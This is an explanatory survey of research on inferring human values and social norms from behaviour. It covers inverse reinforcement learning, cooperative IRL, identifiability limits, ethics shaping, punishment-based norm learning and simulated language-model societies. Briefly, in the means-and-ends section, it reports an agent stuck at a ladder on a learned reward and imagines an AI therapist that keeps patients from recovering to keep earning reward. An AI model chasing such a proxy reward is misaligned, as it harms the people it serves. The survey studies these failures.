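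Suppose a learner watches a human pilot at the nature reserve and considers it equally likely that the pilot's penalty c for scattering the herd is 10 or 50. With the earlier returns (61 or 21 for the straight route, about 38.5 for the detour) and a β of 0.1, the formula gives the pilot a 10% chance of taking the detour when c is 10 and an 85% chance when c is 50. One detour then raises the probability that c is 50 from 50% to about 90%, and three in a row raise it above 99%. The learner's conclusion about the pilot's values also depends on how competent it assumes the pilot is. With a β of 0.01, which assumes a much more careless pilot, the first detour would have raised the probability only to 55%.

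### Teaching and comparing

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward and then act on it. The first is that the robot would adopt the reward as its own, so a robot that watched people in the morning would learn to want coffee for itself. They fix this by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward. The second flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes people act as if no robot were there. This leaves out deliberate teaching, such as explaining the steps of making coffee and showing the robot where the spare coffee is, which teaches it more than watching someone make coffee efficiently.

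In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the human and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot updates its belief about θ as the human acts. Since both gain when the robot learns, the human has a reason to teach it without any extra reward for teaching.

In a worked example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot built to assume this behavior would estimate θ at about 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person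 loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the equilibrium the researchers calculate, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while someone acting alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

A further test used a grid with 500 random reward functions and an algorithm in place of the human. Demonstrations planned to teach the robot beat expert demonstrations on every measure. The robot did best when its model assumed a moderately rational teacher. If the model assumes random behaviour, the robot learns nothing from a demonstration, and if it assumes perfect rationality, too many different rewards predict the same path.

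CIRL demands more of people than ordinary IRL because the human has to know θ and plan each action around what the robot will infer from it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that people may find it easier to demonstrate a task well than to teach it optimally. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the assumption that the human is rational and exponentially reduced the computation required. Their method still assumes that the human has full information about the reward. In ethics, this is harder to defend than the assumption of rationality, because someone who is unsure whether it is wrong to eat meat has no settled θ to teach.

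Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still working out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If an observer knows only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best, but no algorithm is guaranteed to recover how much better that option is. An observer of a novice pilot might therefore learn that the pilot prefers the detour without learning the size of c, which it would need for any trade-off the pilot had not yet faced. The observer can learn how much better the best option is if the person follows the noisy-choice model and their estimates gradually improve.

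Learning from comparisons asks less of people, who only have to say which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer. Researchers usually apply the same noisy model, with the total reward G in each clip taking the place of Q:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

A rater can judge clips of a manoeuvre without being able to fly it. The preference model still assumes that raters make more mistakes when the clips are close in value, and that they judge only the rewards inside each clip. Developers use a model of this kind to train reward models for language models.

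### One habit, several possible rewards

Suppose a person tells the truth 88% of the time when a lie would be convenient. Let Δ be the reward for telling the truth minus the reward for lying. With two options the noisy-choice model becomes

P(truth) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

and a probability of 0.88 makes βΔ about 2. The observations determine this product and neither of its factors.

| Reward difference Δ | Reliability β | What the person would be like |
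|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Prefers honesty and chooses fairly reliably |
| 2 | 1 | Cares twice as much about honesty and slips more easily |
| −1 | −2 | Prefers lying and usually fails to do it |

All three people tell the truth equally often, so watching for longer would not help the learner tell them apart. The difference between the top two rows is harmless if the learner infers every reward from the same person and β is the same for every choice, because a mistake about β then rescales all the rewards by the same factor. The difference matters if the learner already knows some of the rewards. Suppose a pilot takes the detour 88% of the time and the learner knows the rewards for time and delivery. If β is 0.1, the detour must be worth 20 more than the straight route, which makes c about 52.5. If β is 1, the detour must be worth 2 more, which makes c about 34.5. Both values fit every flight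 so far. If the detour now took five minutes instead of four, it would be worth taking only if c were above about 46, so a drone would take the detour under the first estimate and the straight route under the second.

Researchers normally exclude the bottom row by requiring β to be positive. This assumption is sensible, but the person's record of telling the truth doesn't support it, because a negative β fits the record equally well.

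### When nobody knows how rational the person is

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this ambiguity. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer can see at most the policy, π = p(R). Even an observer who knows what the person would do in situations that never come up cannot recover R, because for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

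Such a planner is absurd, and the obvious response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A program can get the policy from any pair that fits by applying p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy:

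- The person values nothing and follows π anyway.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing whatever π prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A preference for simplicity therefore favours these explanations at least as much as a sensible one. Every sensible pair (p, R) also has a mirror image (−p, −R), only a few symbols longer, in which the person has the opposite values and plans to defeat them.

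Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones. They argue that a full account of a person's biases would need a great deal of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The argument about the mirror image is more secure because it does not depend on this conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest of all, its reversal would be almost as simple. Both arguments hold only for programming languages in which the constructions are short, and someone could design a language that abbreviates the sensible pair to a single symbol.

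Their poker example shows that the problem can arise in ordinary situations. Alice calls Bob's bet. If she wants money, she calls because her cards are probably better. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she calls because his confidence suggests that he has an unbeatable hand. These two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning might see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would first have to work out what each part of her reasoning referred to.

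One objection is that people routinely infer each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people share assumptions about values and rationality that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and compare their result to Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Their argument does not rule out that a machine could learn values from behaviour if its designers supplied such assumptions, but the behaviour would not reveal whether those assumptions were wrong.

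Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and may misjudge the results. An observer sees only the choices. If the person mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that works 20% of the time looks to them like one that works 60% of the time. They then behave exactly like someone who judges results correctly and whose options really do have the higher rates, so the observer can only guess which kind of person it is watching.

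People with confirmation bias discount bad news more heavily the surer they are. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect this bias by making a person's favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. The same test can fail when the bias does not depend on what the person believes. It is an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening. A machine would also need a moral justification if it sabotaged people's plans in order to learn what they value.

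### Which rewards the data can distinguish

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what a learner could find out with an exactly correct behavioural model and unlimited data. For noisy choices with a known β, the paper proves that two kinds of change to the reward leave behaviour the same.

One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. For example, Φ could be K above a ranger's hut and zero everywhere else. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a drone that passes over the hut gains 0.9K on arrival and loses K a minute later, which discounting reduces to 0.9K, so the visit doesn't change the total reward. A learner therefore cannot tell from the pilot's flights whether K is zero or 1,000. But if a machine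 used the learned reward with a discount factor of 0.8, the visit would add 0.1K, which equals the reward for a delivery when K is 1,000.

The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. Suppose that flying over the herd scatters it half the time. A reward function could give −50 when the herd scatters and 0 when it stays calm, or the reverse. The average is −25 in both cases, so the pilot flies the same way. In a reserve where the herd scatters nine times out of ten, the averages become −45 and −5, and a machine with the second, wrong function would be more willing to fly over the more nervous animals. A reward that depended only on the state and the action would avoid this ambiguity, but it would stay at −25 in both reserves.

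The table summarises their results for four kinds of data.

| What the learner sees | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|
| Perfect choices | How much better the best actions are, and anything else that does not change which actions are best |
| Noisy choices, known β | Potential shaping, and shifts between outcomes with the same average |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length, known β | Only the rewards for transitions that cannot happen |
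| Error-free comparisons of clips | The scale and, in some environments, everything except the order and sign of the rewards for single steps |

The learner can infer more about people's preferences when they sometimes make mistakes. Someone who always tells the truth reveals only that Δ is positive, while someone who tells it 88% of the time also reveals the size of βΔ. Skalse and colleagues caution that this extra inference depends heavily on the mistakes following the assumed formula exactly.

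The gaps are harmless if the machine acts in the environment where it learned, because every reward that fits noisy choices then ranks all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that this guarantee fails if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change at all. This seriously limits moral learning, because a machine would need its moral reward most in situations where no one had shown it what to do.

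They also examine what happens when the behavioural model is wrong. The noisy-choice model can still identify the best policies if people's most frequent action in each state is the best one. It can still rank all policies correctly if β is wrong, but not if anything else is. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error. Even a small mistake about the discount factor can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Most IRL methods make such a mistake by assuming that people discount the future at a constant rate, although behavioural research suggests that people discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future.

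### Confusing means with ends

A choice can show that a person wants something without showing why. Most people find apologising unpleasant and do it because it may lead to reconciliation. A machine that learned to value apologies for themselves might keep apologising without ever repairing a relationship. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that in some environments a slight confusion of means with ends leads to the worst possible result.

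They distinguish the reward r of a state from its value V, which includes the rewards the person expects to follow. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − δ)r + δV

where the degree of conflation δ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Their main example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which pays a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward, so the agent should keep going round. The worst it can do is stay at the instrumental goal for ever, for an average of −1.

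The theorem is that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, there are a large enough M and a small enough ε for which an agent that maximises r̂ will stay at the instrumental goal forever. Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. Going round earns a true average reward of about 0.97. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1, but its value is about 97 higher than that of the common state, because the reward of 100 is only one step away. If δ is just over 0.02, the learned reward for staying at the instrumental goal exceeds the learned average for going round, so the agent never leaves.

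Marklund and colleagues also show how comparisons can produce the confusion. Suppose raters judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, while the learning algorithm assumes they count only the rewards. If the clips are single steps from a shared starting point and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data r̂ equals V plus a constant, so reward and value are completely conflated. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer clips, r̂ is a mixture of reward and value.

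According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable if states with high reward are hard to revisit and some states with high value but below-average reward are easy to revisit. They describe other researchers' experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching the key it needed. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It learns to reward short periods of resisting a compulsion, which are a step towards recovery, and keeps patients repeating them because a cured patient would bring no more reward.

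The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for most real cases. Whether the confusion does harm also depends on its form. They cite a result that the best policies remain optimal if the learned reward measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. The problem can occur even when people are rational. In the proof, the raters judge outcomes sensibly, and the error is in the learner's assumption about what they are judging.

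### Adding assumptions about people

One response to these results is to model human error better. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together. It mentions a daily smoker who wishes to quit, much like the addict in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. A noisy-choice model could predict the smoker's behaviour well and still misidentify what they value, because the smoker always errs in the same direction.

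The main bias that Evans and colleagues model is hyperbolic discounting, which can divide the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. A person who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In one example, someone walking to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Someone who foresees the temptation takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In a test with three outings, a person ends up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without the bias infers that the person prefers doughnuts, while their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

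Evans and colleagues checked this against human judgement, and 54% of 50 subjects also chose the café. This is weak support, because the stated margin of error of 7 percentage points already includes an even split, and the usual formula for a 95% margin with 50 people gives about 14. The inference also depends on the assumption that the person's undiscounted preference is the real one, which can't be tested from the choices. Someone else might say that this person loves doughnuts and goes to the café out of guilt.

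Another reply is to combine several kinds of evidence. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either does alone, if each can settle something the other cannot. They add that most sources have similar gaps within a single environment, so observing people in several environments may help more. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a learned reward will carry over to new environments if the transition probabilities in the training environments differ enough. However, adding environments does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an unknown bias can affect choices in all of them.

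Stated preferences are a more promising addition. If the person who tells the truth 88% of the time also says that lying is wrong, the reversed explanation becomes much less plausible, though still possible, since someone who always acts against their preferences might also misreport them. The learner also has to assume, as Everitt and colleagues suggest, that stating a preference is easier than acting on it.

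Armstrong and Mindermann recommend looking for the smallest set of normative assumptions that would let a learner infer the rest from data. Designers would write down claims such as "people choose the better option more often than the worse one" and let others dispute them. This is the best reply, because every learner already relies on such claims and written ones are easier to correct. But it moves part of the moral problem back to the designers, who had hoped to learn the answer from behaviour.

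### Choices against principle

The preferences of the pilots paid per delivery carried no moral information. A person's preferences can also go against their principles. Suppose someone believes they ought to give to charity when asked, but gives only one time in ten. In the noisy-choice model, βΔ is then about −2.2, so if β is positive, the person prefers to keep the money. That may accurately describe what they want at the moment of choice, but it is the opposite of their principle. Assuming a positive β gave a sensible answer for the truthful person, but it gives the wrong moral answer here because this person breaks their principle more often than they keep it.

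Smart and colleagues trace the practice of using preferences in place of values to revealed preference theory, and list the claim that preferences adequately represent human values as one of its core assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider revealed preference an acceptable approximation in many cases, but note that people who fail to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

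The lies that the truthful person tells on 12% of occasions are also hard to interpret. If they spare other people's feelings, they may reflect a considered view that kindness sometimes matters more than honesty. If they are on expense claims, even the person telling them probably disapproves. A learner using the noisy-choice model treats both kinds of lie as slips if it ignores the circumstances, and as trade-offs if it takes them into account. The learner already needs some idea of which motives are moral to classify the first kind as a moral judgement and the second as a lapse.

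CIRL does not help with this. A robot that maximises its user's reward will not seek coffee for itself, but it also has no reason to refuse to help the user with a false expense claim. The employer's interests count only as far as the user cares about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that serves a group of people with competing objectives as a possible extension, but their game has only one human.

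A defender of the method could widen the evidence to include what people regret, what they hide and what they teach their children. Such behaviour reveals more about people's principles than their purchases or routes do, and a learner could use it without a complete moral theory. The learner would still need a way to weight this evidence. If the person who refuses nine requests out of ten says that they ought to give and seems ashamed of refusing, designers might reasonably count this for more than the refusals, although someone who only wanted to look generous could leave the same record.

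## Learning moral norms from ordinary social behaviour

Someone who refuses nine charity requests out of ten is a poor guide to what people think they ought to do, but a crowd may be a better one. If people in a crowd have many different aims, whatever their behaviour has in common probably doesn't come from any single aim, and it might come from norms that nearly all of them accept. Researchers have built agents that learn from such behaviour, and others that learn from the approval and punishment that go with it.

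### Turning everyday behaviour into a reward

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people are trying to achieve. In one of their examples, the designer of a supermarket shopping robot wants to write a reward for finding and paying for items without also listing rewards for helping a lost child or reporting a wet floor. IRL could learn such conduct from shoppers, but it would need many recordings of people shopping, some of whom might shop badly. Recordings of people walking, jogging or wandering about are much easier to collect. Wu and Lin use recordings like these to correct the robot's conduct, and use the hand-written reward to teach it the task.

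Their method, ethics shaping, compares two policies. Let q(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a in the present state, and h(a) the probability that a person would, as estimated from the recordings. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart the policies are:

D = Σ q(a) ln(q(a) / h(a))

It is zero when they agree. After each action the agent receives the task reward plus an extra reward F(a):

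- F(a) = −cₙD if q(a) > h(a) and h(a) < τₙ
- F(a) = +cₚD if q(a) < h(a) and h(a) > τₚ
- F(a) = 0 in all other cases

The low threshold τₙ picks out actions that people almost never take, which Wu and Lin treat as unethical. The high threshold τₚ picks out actions that people almost always take, which they treat as duties. The constants cₙ and cₚ set the size of the penalties and bonuses.

Suppose the drone is equally likely to fly over the herd or go round it, while a person, as estimated from the recordings, has a 5% chance of flying over and a 95% chance of going round. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95), or about 0.83. If τₙ is 0.1, the drone receives a penalty of 0.83cₙ for flying over the herd. If τₚ is 0.9, it also receives a bonus of 0.83cₚ for going round.

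The penalty shrinks as the drone improves. When it flies over the herd one time in ten, D is about 0.02, and at one time in twenty the penalty disappears. On the earlier figures, the straight route is worth 32.5 more than the detour if there is no penalty for scattering the herd. Ignoring the bonus, cₙ would have to be about 39 to cancel this advantage when the drone flies over the herd half the time, and nearly 1,600 when it does so one time in ten. The designer therefore still decides how much ethical conduct is worth in units of the task. Ji and colleagues make ethics shaping sound like the manual reward design that Wu and Lin wanted to avoid. This is partly right, because someone still has to choose two thresholds and two constants, even though nobody has to list the ethical cases.

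The estimate h(a) also differs from the share of people who took the action. Wu and Lin borrowed their formula from work on trainers who label actions right or wrong, and treat each recorded action as a "right" label with a confidence C. With two actions, if one appears d times more often than the other in the recordings, the odds in its favour are

(C / (1 − C))ᵈ

Wu and Lin set C at 0.95, which makes the odds 19ᵈ. One extra recording produces the 95% in the example, and two produce 99.7%. If 51 pilots go round the herd and 49 fly over it, the formula puts the chance that a person goes round at 99.7%, and the agent learns that people almost never fly over it. The formula assumes that each state has one best action, so more labels should make the learner surer of it. This makes sense for a trainer's labels, but in a divided population the formula makes a narrow majority look nearly unanimous.

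### Tests with simulated people

Wu and Lin tested the method on three tasks. In one, a robot starts in the corner of a 10 by 10 grid and has to fetch milk from the opposite corner. Sixteen babies are on the grid, and five of them are crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet. The task reward is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for any other step, so it doesn't depend on how the robot treats the babies. The robot can take any of 48,620 shortest routes, each 18 steps long, so it has many options for treating the babies well without arriving late.

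With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it learned the route about as quickly as before. It also comforted more babies than the people it learned from, because they reacted only to babies next to them. Reinforcement learning passes rewards back along the route, which lets the robot plan ahead.

The other tasks simulate a car that is faster than the surrounding traffic and can change lanes. It loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight. In one version, wounded cats lie in the road. Ethics shaping significantly reduced the number of cats the car hit, with no significant change in collisions or total reward. In the other version, elderly people with dementia are stranded in the traffic, and the car rescues them by driving through their positions. The car with ethics shaping rescued significantly more people and had about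 as many collisions as the car without it, but its total reward was slightly lower because it had to change lanes more often.

All the people in these tests were simulated. For the milk task, Wu and Lin generated random walks that followed two rules with a probability of 0.95: do not step on quiet babies, and comfort crying babies nearby. For the driving tasks, they generated trajectories by rule, with some randomness. In the first version, for example, drivers prioritised avoiding cats over avoiding other cars. The tests show that the method can recover a rule from data that mostly follow it and then apply it to a different task. Because the simulated behaviour was designed to be mostly ethical, the tests are not evidence that most real behaviour is ethical. The random walks are also unusually good training data because the walkers have no goals of their own. Real people in a hurry share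 a motive to ignore a crying baby, and combining data from people with different goals, such as joggers and shoppers, would not remove it.

Wu and Lin present ethics shaping as an answer to two objections that Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz raised against IRL in 2017. One is that a learner may inherit unethical biases from its data. Wu and Lin reply that their data need not come from people who are good at the task or even attempting it, and that the data will reflect a universal ethical code because most people obey it. This is a reasonable answer to biases that come from a particular aim, such as the haste of couriers, but it does not address prejudices shared by people with different aims, such as couriers, joggers and shoppers.

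The other objection is that IRL cannot infer norms that extend over time unless each state records enough of the agent's history. The operator's promise to the park rangers is such a case. Wu and Lin reply that the learner could keep a queue of recent recordings for each state, so that a penalty would disappear when people stopped observing the norm. This helps when norms change, but it does not meet the objection, because a queue does not show the drone that a promise is in force. According to Wu and Lin, Arnold and colleagues propose stating norms in logic and letting the agent maximise reward only among the actions that satisfy them best.

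### Learning from punishment

A newcomer can also learn from how people react to what others do. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), using populations of 12 agents. In each 1,000-step episode, eight of the agents gathered berries together. A berry was worth 4 points, but pink berries were poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent began to get only 1 point for each further berry. Agents could also fire a beam at each other, in which case the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

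In one condition, the pink berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent that then hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In another condition, a harmless berry was also taboo. A control condition had no taboos.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison because too much happened between eating the berry and feeling the effect. Punishment came much sooner, and agents in both taboo conditions learned to avoid the pink berries. Their groups collected more reward than groups without taboos, even with the losses from punishment included. More surprisingly, groups with the additional, pointless taboo did better for a while than groups with only the useful one. The difference was significant in three of ten training periods, and in two after correction for multiple comparisons. According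 to Köster and colleagues, the extra taboo gave agents more practice at punishing offenders, so they became good at it sooner, and this taught the others to avoid the poison.

The researchers then placed trained agents one at a time in a room containing only a single berry. The agents still avoided the berries that had been taboo, including the harmless one, although nobody was there to punish them. The habit outlasted the enforcement, at least in this test, where the agents could not learn anything new. They had no way to discover that only one of the taboos protected them.

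What the agents learned also depended on the point values. Eating a harmless taboo berry earns an agent 4 points and being punished loses it 35, so if nothing else is at stake, eating the berry raises its expected score whenever the chance of punishment is below 4 in 35, or about 11%. The experimenters chose the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing. If they had marked agents for sharing food instead, the same rewards would presumably have taught the agents not to share.

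*Appropriate* describes what these agents learned better than *moral* does, because an agent can know exactly which behaviour a group will accept without knowing whether the group is right to accept it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) credits the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who also worked on the berry experiment, with a critical part in most of its ideas.

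### Inferring the rules a group shares

An agent that learns from its own punishments has to break a norm to discover it. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) designed agents that learn norms by watching others. Each agent assumes that the others follow a common set of norms while pursuing their own interests, and tries to work out what those norms are.

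A norm ν in their model is a rule that takes an agent's whole history h and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. If C(ν) is the cost that the agent attaches to violating the norm and P(ν) is its current belief that the norm holds, its reward becomes

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) C(ν) ν(h)

Prohibitions rule out an action with a certain effect, such as walking onto someone else's land where there are apples. Obligations have a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps. These norms address Arnold and colleagues' point about time better than Wu and Lin's queue does, because a rule about histories can refer to earlier events.

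The agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and behaviour that goes against someone's own interest is the strongest evidence. Suppose a hungry agent is three times as likely to walk round an apple on another's land if there is a norm against taking it. A newcomer who gave the norm a 5% chance would raise this to about 59% after seeing three such detours and 97% after six. Unlike a simple count of detours, this method accounts for other reasons for the behaviour. Pilots paid by the delivery who still go round the herd of antelope are probably following a norm, but a detour to catch a better wind is not evidence of one.

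In the main test, a new agent watched three experienced agents follow five norms, which it had to identify from 68 candidates. It learned most of them within 300 steps, while earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions. Its beliefs over time were averaged over 13 runs, and a norm counted as believed once its probability reached 95%.

| Part of the 300 steps completed | Real norms that the newcomer believed | Believed norms that were real |
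|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 83% | 32% |

By the end, the newcomer had found about four of the five norms and, going by these averages, had also come to believe in about nine that nobody held. Some of these overlapped with real ones, since a duty to clean the river at 30% pollution is much like a duty to clean it at 40%. Others were accidental. For instance, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55% polluted, so the newcomer never saw anyone move about when it was that dirty and concluded that doing so was forbidden.

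It also missed a norm that was in force. Farmers had to pay the cleaners in apples, but they often failed to catch up with the cleaner they owed. The newcomer gave this duty an average probability of only 0.4, because trying and failing to meet an obligation looks much like having no obligation.

In another experiment, where agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them, the population lost all its initial obligations, even when agents lived for 600 steps. Prohibitions survived even with lifespans of only 50 steps, since everyone observed them constantly. Each obligation applied to just one role, so a new cleaner had only one older cleaner to learn from. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suspect that their design contributed, because every ten steps agents reconsidered which norms to follow, and they often abandoned an obligation halfway through.

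When three agents started without any norms, they watched each other, tried out rules and eventually agreed on a set, many of which were useless. Agents that dislike breaking norms, regardless of the consequences, will keep a pointless norm going once they believe in it. The five norms chosen by the experimenters increased the group's total reward and kept most of the apple fields alive. The learning procedure was the same in both cases, so the benefit came from the choice of norms.

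### A society of language models

Researchers can use language models to simulate conversations about moral questions. One example, the simulated society in Ji and colleagues' survey, comes from *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (2024). Liu, Yang and colleagues argue there that people acquire values through social interaction, while language models train in isolation. They created three societies, each with 100 language-model agents on a 10 by 10 grid, and drew on a pool of 9,662 sensitive or controversial questions, such as how to steal from a cash register. An agent drafted an answer, some of the others rated it and explained their ratings, and the agent revised it. Each agent also had a memory of its earlier answers, which made its opinions more consistent.

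The researchers turned these exchanges into 169,000 training examples for a small model that other developers had trained to follow instructions. The model learned to imitate highly rated answers, criticise answers and repair bad ones. Human raters scored its replies to sensitive questions at 7.35 out of 10 on average, up from 5.49 before this training and close to ChatGPT's 7.72. When the prompt also contained a harmful answer meant to mislead it, its score rose from 2.52 to 8.23. Its accuracy in choosing the moral action in short stories rose from 40% to 78%.

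However, the agents were told what their society valued. They rated how well each answer fitted "shared social values", which their instructions listed as harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. The human raters received the same list. The experiment therefore shows that conversation can turn a stated set of values into good training data, but not that the values emerged from the conversation. Replacing the agents with ones that no reward model had shaped made almost no difference (7.31 instead of 7.35), which also suggests that the result depended mostly on the instructions.

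Liu and colleagues also trained the model on data from a simulation with a single agent, which allows a rough estimate of what the society contributed.

| Training data | Replies to sensitive questions | Replies to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 5.49 | 10.6 |
| With data from a single agent | 7.22 | 11.5 |
| With data from the society | 7.35 | 13.7 |

Higher scores are better in both columns. The single agent achieved 93% of the improvement on sensitive questions but only 29% of it on toxic prompts. Discussion among many agents seems to have made the model less likely to respond badly to toxic prompts, with little change in how it answered ordinary requests.

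Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents probably reflect mainstream opinion and that the simulation treats norms as fixed. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024) also warns that its simulated scenes and the model's interpretation of human values may be inaccurate. A simulated society can only pass on norms that its designers wrote down or that its models had already learned from people.

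### Divided opinion and later training

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse mathematically what an agent learns when its surroundings sometimes reward it for completing a task and sometimes for obeying a rule of conduct. They imagine a large population of copies of the agent, all facing the same situation, where only copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. If people reward doing the task 80% of the time and obeying the rule 20% of the time, a population that always does the task dies out the first time people reward obeying the rule. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of copies do the task and 20% obey the rule.

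This matching treats divided opinion very differently from ethics shaping. If 51% of people reward one action and 49% the other, Brennan and colleagues' best population splits in the same proportions, while Wu and Lin's formula gives the minority almost no influence. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that maximises its own expected reward always takes the action with 51% support. None of this shows which side is right. Matching also has an odd result in moral cases. If people reward breaking a confidence one time in five, a fifth of the copies in the matching population break confidences.

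Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that starts with no expectations and keeps count of the rewards. Suppose it has met a situation m times and people always rewarded the rule. It then moves to a training environment that rewards only the task, and meets the situation n more times. Its probability of breaking the rule is now

(1 + n) / (2 + m + n)

After 100 experiences with people, the agent's risk of breaking the rule on any one occasion starts at about 1% and takes another 100 experiences to reach 50%. The agent is likely to break the rule much sooner than that, because the risk accumulates over repeated occasions. A first violation becomes more likely than not after 12 occasions, and after only 37 even if the agent starts with 1,000 experiences with people.

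An agent that gives more weight to recent experience loses the norm faster. If each new experience moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever was just rewarded, seven occasions are enough to reverse any amount of earlier learning. In experiments, small neural networks that trained only on their latest experience broke rules more than 97% of the time after an average of 3.5 occasions per situation in the task-only environment. A network that rehearsed its whole history broke them 12% of the time after 21 occasions per situation. However, an agent that weighs all its experience equally is slow to adapt when people change their minds.

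These results describe how well an agent retains what its surroundings rewarded. Brennan and colleagues state that this may be the wrong thing to retain: "Selection favors what an environment rewards, not necessarily what humans ought to value".

### From common to right

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* reports that the behaviours adults speak of approvingly are, on average, more common than other behaviours, which is some reason to treat common behaviour as a guide to approved behaviour. Most people queue, leave strangers' property alone and steer round pedestrians, and a robot that copied them would cause less trouble than one with no norms. Wu and Lin limit their claim to universal guidelines of this sort, which do not depend on what a person is trying to do.

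The same review also gives a reason to be careful about treating punishment as evidence of a moral norm. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike what is unexpected, so much everyday punishment may simply be unfriendliness towards unusual behaviour. If so, when a learner finds that an action is both rare and punished, the punishment may only reflect the rarity and add no separate evidence that the action is wrong.

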